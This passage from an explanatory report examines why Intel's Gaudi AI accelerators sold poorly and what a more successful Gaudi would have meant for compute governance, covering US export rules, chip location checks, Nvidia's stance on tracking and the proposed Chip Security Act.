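A company that spends months tuning its programs for a chip needs to know that it can buy compatible chips later. Gaudi's future was in doubt even before Gaudi 3 went on sale, as the "final hurrah" headline of April 2024 shows. Intel planned to follow Gaudi 3 with Falcon Shores, a GPU. To reassure buyers, the September 2024 brochure promised that Gaudi 3 would be "software-compatible with next-generation Intel GPUs".

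In January 2025, Intel cancelled Falcon Shores as a product and kept it only for internal testing. Work on Gaudi's Linux driver, which lets the operating system control the chip, also lapsed. The cancellation came too late to explain Gaudi's poor sales in 2024, which may have contributed to it. But customers in 2024 already knew that Intel planned to replace Gaudi with a different kind of chip, which gave them a good reason not to invest in software for Gaudi.

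AMD also had a disappointing chip, the MI325X, which launched in October 2024 and met weak demand. Epoch AI estimates that AMD's quarterly Instinct revenue fell from about $1.8 billion at the end of 2024 to between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion by spring 2025, partly because of export controls. AMD released the MI350 series in June 2025, and revenue recovered. By November 2026, AMD was claiming that its MI455X ran up to 30% faster than Nvidia's new Vera Rubin on one MLPerf test (Hart, 2026, *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*). Customers who had adapted their software to an earlier Instinct chip could move it to these newer ones.

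This is probably the clearest difference between AMD and Intel, though its effect is hard to separate from that of AMD's better memory and earlier launch. Assured demand explains most of why Google's and Amazon's chips spread further than Gaudi.

Intel announced its next data-centre chip, Crescent Island, in October 2025, together with a design for racks of Gaudi 3s (StorageReview, *Intel Targets AI inference at OCP 2025 with Crescent Island GPU*, 2025). The chip is a GPU for inference, on an air-cooled card that uses 350 watts. Intel engineers Mohan and Jiang say in their presentation *Crescent Island* (2026) that the design allows up to 480 gigabytes of memory, although Intel's own card has 160. The memory is LPDDR5X, a low-power type common in laptops, so the chip does not need scarce HBM.

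The disadvantage of Crescent Island, which Intel now markets as the GPU D270, is its speed. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* gives a memory bandwidth of 1.5 terabytes a second, about 40% of Gaudi 3's, and a peak 8-bit speed of 1.3 petaflops, about two-thirds of an H100's. *Intel Benchmarks Show 350W GPU D270 Beating NVIDIA’s RTX PRO 6000* (Killian, 2026) covers benchmarks in which Intel compares the chip with a card that Nvidia sells for workstations and ordinary servers, well below Nvidia's largest AI systems. Intel has also planned a larger accelerator, Jaguar Shores, which will use the latest HBM, according to Tom's Hardware.

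### Gaudi and Intel in late 2026

IBM Cloud became the first major provider to deploy Gaudi 3 at scale in May 2025, according to AI Magazine (2025), and Intel's website still offered the chip in July 2026. But when Mohan and Jiang presented Intel's range of AI accelerators the following month, they listed the SN50, a data-centre chip from the start-up SambaNova, and not Gaudi. The $361 million write-off in 2025 suggests that Intel had made or ordered considerably more than it could sell.

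In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel for a stake of about 4%. Under the same agreement, Intel is to design processors that manage the GPUs' work in Nvidia's AI servers, as well as PC chips that include Nvidia graphics. The stake does not give Nvidia control, and Intel has continued to develop Crescent Island. But Intel now stands to earn more when Nvidia sells more AI servers, so it has less to gain from taking Nvidia's customers, while AMD, Google and Amazon have no comparable reason to hold back.

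### Can AI write the missing software?

In November 2026 the company Standard Kernel announced that it had used AI to rewrite software for Gaudi 2, and that the four-year-old chip now generated tokens 60% faster than an H100. Wedelek (2026), in *W specyficznych rozwiązaniach Intel Gaudi 2 jest bardziej efektywny niż HX100*, describes the test. Each chip ran Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter Chinese model, in 8-bit form and handled 16 requests at once. The requests were each 70,000 tokens long and shared the same first 95%, as if many users were asking short questions about the same long document. Gaudi 2 was also 8% faster at processing the input.

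With the new software, Gaudi 2 generated tokens 2.84 times as fast and processed input 3.21 times as fast. Before the rewrite, it must have run at about 56% and 34% of the H100's speed, respectively. This agrees with MPAK (2026), who says in *Ускоритель Intel был в два-три раза медленнее Nvidia H100, а теперь быстрее* that it had been two to three times slower than the H100. MPAK also stresses that Standard Kernel tested only one model.

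Standard Kernel also reported that Gaudi 2 generated 9.4 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100, mostly because it was cheaper to rent. Gaudi 2 cost $0.60 an hour and the H100 $3.50, a ratio of 5.8, and Gaudi 2's speed advantage of 1.6 accounts for the rest. Even with the old software, at 0.56 times the H100's speed, Gaudi 2 would have generated about 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar (0.56 × 5.8). Its rent was still low, which suggests customers were avoiding it for reasons other than the cost per token. The H100 cost only 1.4 times as much as the newer Gaudi 3 on IBM Cloud, where Signal65 compared the two.

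The speed comparison may also favor Gaudi. Generating tokens depends mainly on reading memory, and an H100 can read about 36% more per second than a Gaudi 2, so it should normally be faster if both chips run equally good software. One possible explanation is that the 16 requests share the same opening. A program that reads the opening once for all of them does far less work than one that reads it 16 times, and an H100 could use the same method. A fair test would need H100 software tuned just as thoroughly.

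Standard Kernel has a commercial interest in the result. It raised $20 million to develop AI that writes code for accelerators, according to Silicon Wire's *Standard Kernel Raises $20M*. But AI has become better at writing this code. In early 2025, leading models matched PyTorch's standard speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks in KernelBench, a test of AI-written kernels. By mid-2025, Stanford researchers had AI-written kernels that beat PyTorch on several individual operations, by 12% on softmax and by a factor of almost five on another common operation.

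The Gaudi 2 result strengthens the case that software held the chip back, because Standard Kernel did not change the hardware. It also suggests that weak software will be less of a handicap in future. If AI can do in days what once took a team of specialists months, a company with eight servers can afford to adapt its programs to an unfamiliar chip. Nvidia and AMD can use the same tools, however, so a rival's chips may become easier to adopt without becoming any faster relative to Nvidia's. Faster kernels also don't assure customers that the manufacturer will maintain its drivers or release a compatible successor. The rent of $0.60 an hour reflects weak demand for Gaudi 2. If better software attracted many customers, the owners of the remaining chips could charge more, and much of the saving would disappear.

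## What does Gaudi's limited uptake imply for compute governance and chip-based oversight?

Compute governance means overseeing how people develop and use AI by controlling computing hardware or knowing who has it. Its advocates usually see the small number of chip suppliers as an advantage, while supporters of Gaudi saw it as a problem. The two views are compatible, since a market with few sellers can be easy to regulate but bad for buyers.

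Sastry and colleagues argue that hardware is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI also needs, because it has four properties. Large AI projects are detectable, since they require thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Finally, few companies supply them, which strengthens the other three properties. A regulator has few firms to ask about where chips went, and a buyer who is refused has few alternatives, because a new supplier takes years to establish.

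These properties could let a government learn who is building large AI systems, steer computing capacity towards particular uses, and cut off developers who break the rules. But Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could centralise power, since a body that decides who gets chips also influences who can build advanced AI. They recommend limiting controls to industrial-scale computing, adding procedural safeguards, and periodically reviewing which hardware is covered.

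That warning concerns the power of whoever runs the controls, but a dominant chip designer raises a similar worry. Its buyers pay high prices and depend on CUDA, and it may become strong enough to resist regulation. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that a firm with market power can afford to seek political influence and has good reason to, since that influence protects its market position.

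### If Gaudi had taken five points from Nvidia

Suppose Gaudi had won 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, all of it at Nvidia's expense. Nvidia's share would have been 60% instead of 65%, and the HHI for chip design would have fallen by

65² − 60² − 5² = 4,225 − 3,600 − 25 = 600,

from 4,600–4,800 to about 4,000–4,200. This is still more than twice the level that US authorities consider highly concentrated. To bring the index below that level, Nvidia's share would have to drop to around 35%, even if all the business it lost went to firms too small to affect the calculation.

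Five percentage points was also far more than Gaudi could plausibly have won. That is about 800,000 of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. That many Gaudi 3s would have cost $12.5 billion at list price, 25 times the 2024 sales forecast that Intel abandoned.

Manufacturing would have stayed just as concentrated, because TSMC makes Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 as well as Nvidia's chips. Governments therefore would have kept most of their means of control, as a comparison of the companies that each kind of control acts on suggests:

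| Control | Companies that have to act | Effect of a successful Gaudi |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and location functions in the chip | every chip designer | one more design to test and keep updated |
| Export licences based on chip speed | exporters of any brand | almost none |
| Checks on who orders advanced chips | foundries and packaging firms, mainly TSMC | none while TSMC makes Gaudi |
| Limits on the supply of HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | none, because Gaudi uses HBM |
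| Checks on who rents computing power | data-centre owners | more small owners, if businesses installed their own servers |

Of the tools for governing compute, only functions built into chips depend much on how many companies design chips. Wider uptake of Gaudi would also have spread some capacity among businesses with a few servers each, which are harder to detect than a large data centre. But Sastry and colleagues would exclude computing on that scale from governance.

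If Intel had made Gaudi in its own factories, regulators would have had a second manufacturer to watch, and buyers would have had an alternative to TSMC. But Intel's factories, like TSMC's, would have needed equipment from the Dutch company ASML, which makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Akimitsu gives the market for these machines an HHI of 10,000 and points out that antitrust authorities can't do much about suppliers in other countries, which is why governments turn to export controls and industrial policy.

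### How export rules apply to every brand

US export rules mostly set technical limits, so a small market share does not exempt a chip. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send a chip to China if it was above a certain speed and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The second figure counted traffic in both directions but left out memory. Gaudi 2 has 24 network ports, each of which carries 100 gigabits a second in each direction. With eight bits to a byte, its ports alone reached the limit:

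24 × 100 ÷ 8 × 2 = 600 gigabytes a second.

In July 2023 Intel launched a version of Gaudi for China with 21 ports, which together carry 525 gigabytes a second. The chip's connection to its host processor adds about 64, for a total of about 589. A twenty-second port would have raised the total to about 614, so Intel seems to have kept as many ports as the US export rule allowed. Nvidia similarly sold China the A800, a version of the A100 with slower connections.

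In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the connection limit and made total processing performance its main measure. This is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The threshold is 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips with high performance for their area. Gaudi 2 can do about 865 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 865 × 8 = 6,920 regardless of how many ports it has. The version for China was therefore restricted too. Gaudi 3 is about twice as fast as Gaudi 2 in 8-bit arithmetic, and Crescent Island, Intel's newer inference chip, scores about 10,400, so both also exceed the threshold.

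Even when officials name products, they tend to include similar ones. In April 2025 the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for "the Nvidia H20, AMD MI308, and their equivalents" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A Senate bill that December would have suspended export licences for any chip more powerful than those already approved for China. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) mentions AMD and Google chips among those affected.

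The US government also loosened its export controls in early 2026, when it replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell certain chips to China. President Trump had already agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 there in return for a 25% fee, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. The fee gives the government a financial interest in sales it is supposed to restrict.

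The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes three main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with US headquarters, or with a US parent, are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.
- Exporters also need a licence for chips going to overseas data centres that remotely supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommendation systems are exempt.
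- Foundries and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is unrestricted when its designer comes from a country that faces licence requirements.

The third change builds on an earlier rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must presume an advanced logic chip belongs to a restricted class unless the designer is approved or authorised, or the manufacturer can overcome the presumption another way. This control works through TSMC and the packaging firms, so it would work much the same with seven chip designers as with six.

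Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 both exceed the 2023 threshold, so a Malaysian company that wanted either for its own servers would need the same kind of licence as one that wanted Nvidia's chips.

### What chip-based oversight needs from a designer

An export licence determines where a seller may send a chip, but someone may later move it elsewhere. Chip-based oversight uses functions in the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) to report or limit where or how someone uses the chip.

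Two reports from January 2024 developed the idea. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It proposed a security module that could check whether a chip had up-to-date firmware and a valid licence. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, from the research organisation RAND, examined licences of this kind, as well as limits on which chips can be linked into a larger system.

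Checking a chip's location, a more modest aim, requires three things from its designer. The first is a secure identity for each chip. The designer stores a secret key in the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a random number sent by a server. A correct signature proves which chip replied, without revealing the key. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes a proposal by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, to use such challenges to verify that chips are where they should be.

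The chip also needs signed firmware, meaning it accepts only software with the designer's digital signature. Otherwise the server could not rely on the program that responds to it.

Finally, TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* explains that the server can estimate the distance by timing the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go there and back, so a chip that replies within t milliseconds is at most about 100 × t kilometres away. A reply after 5 milliseconds puts it within about 500 kilometres. Network delays make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the method gives only a rough location. Fist told reporters that it could identify the country.

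Foster said much of this technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Two sources said Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own chips, called TPUs, across all its data centres to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

Each additional designer would have to build these functions and then fix security flaws for as long as customers use the chips. Continued fixes could have been a problem with Gaudi, since work on its Linux driver lapsed after Intel changed its plans. A manufacturer that loses interest in a product may leave thousands of working chips with firmware that nobody updates. A few rivals with lasting products would therefore be better for chip-based oversight than many short-lived ones.

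### Has Nvidia's dominance helped or hindered oversight?

Nvidia's response to these proposals has changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of its AI chips being smuggled to China (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). That August Nvidia denied that its products contained kill switches or backdoors and opposed adding any, because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

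The objection to kill switches is serious, and Nvidia's dominance strengthens it because a flaw in a shut-off function common to all Nvidia's chips could put most of the world's AI computing capacity at risk. With more designers, a single flaw would affect fewer chips.

That objection is weaker against location checks, which don't need the ability to shut chips down. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond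 to a request for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the requirements, says that Nvidia has also described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop", and that prototypes already run on H100s.

By the end of November 2026, Nvidia was promoting its own tracking system, a free tool called Fleet Intelligence that verifies the location and identity of GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia also supported the new rules on remote access and asked Congress to write them into law. At the time, US authorities were investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, over suspected smuggling to China.

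On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, that Nvidia's responsibility was to "comply fully" with government policy, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

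These events give both sides of the dispute some support. Once Nvidia changed its policy, it could impose location checks on many customers without waiting for a law, which would have been harder in a market of ten equal designers. But it did so 18 months after lawmakers introduced a tracking bill, and it chose which customers to include. Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, about a fifth of the number Omdia estimates Nvidia sold in one quarter of 2023. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asking whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight".

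A more successful Gaudi might have weakened Nvidia's position in this debate. If Intel had sold chips with working location checks, the industry would have found it harder to call such checks infeasible. But Intel could equally have opposed the requirements, since competing chipmakers often share an interest in avoiding regulation. A company that adopted the checks voluntarily might also have been at a disadvantage with some buyers. A legal requirement for all brands would avoid this problem.

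### What would the Chip Security Act require?

The main US proposal for such a requirement is the Chip Security Act, which was not yet law in early December 2026. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July, Congress was moving to put three export control measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill. In November, the Chip Security Act was still being considered for the Senate's defence bill.

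The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or transfer to or within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to reveal, as far as practicable, whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. It could be a signal from the chip showing its location, but the department could instead accept inspections or statements from the companies involved. If it chose inspections, designers might not have to change their chips, and the number of designers would hardly matter.

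Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections can be. Rehman, who has no legal background, also considers the deadlines much too long given the pace of AI progress.

The bill is narrower than some earlier ideas; Foster had also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* analyses an earlier draft and says that the draft avoided mandatory kill switches, excluded consumer hardware and left more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down, for later study. The bill would probably cover a data-centre accelerator like Gaudi when it crossed a border, but the committee's text does not apply to chips that stay in the United States.

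### Chips that Google and Amazon keep for themselves

Google and Amazon install most of their accelerators in their own data centres, so they should already know where the chips are. Location checks are less useful there than on a chip that may pass through several resellers. Who uses the chips matters more, since a customer in another country can rent them remotely. Scott told the Senate hearing of reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A location check would not detect this, because the chips had not moved. The data-centre owner has to investigate its customers, as the November 2026 rule requires.

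Keeping chips in-house also removes a source of independent evidence. If Nvidia checks the location of GPUs in another company's data centre, an investigator can compare the two companies' records. But if Google checks its own TPUs, the same company designs the chip, signs the firmware, owns the building and keeps the records. An outside auditor would therefore need access to the site and a separate count of the chips. TSMC could help provide that count because it knows how many it has made.

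The new export rule includes an exemption for US-headquartered firms that lets Google and Amazon send chips to their own data centres in the five newly restricted countries without a licence, if they meet the reporting requirements. But the exemption concerns who owns the chips, so the separate restriction on remote access can still apply if a data centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies.

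Under the Chip Security Act, the requirement would depend on whether a chip goes abroad, not on whether it is sold. Under the committee's text, a TPU in Google's data centre in Iowa would be outside the requirement, but one that Google shipped to its own data centre in Singapore could fall under it. If Google sold TPUs for other companies to install, it would no longer control where they went, and they would need the same location checks as an H100 or a Gaudi.
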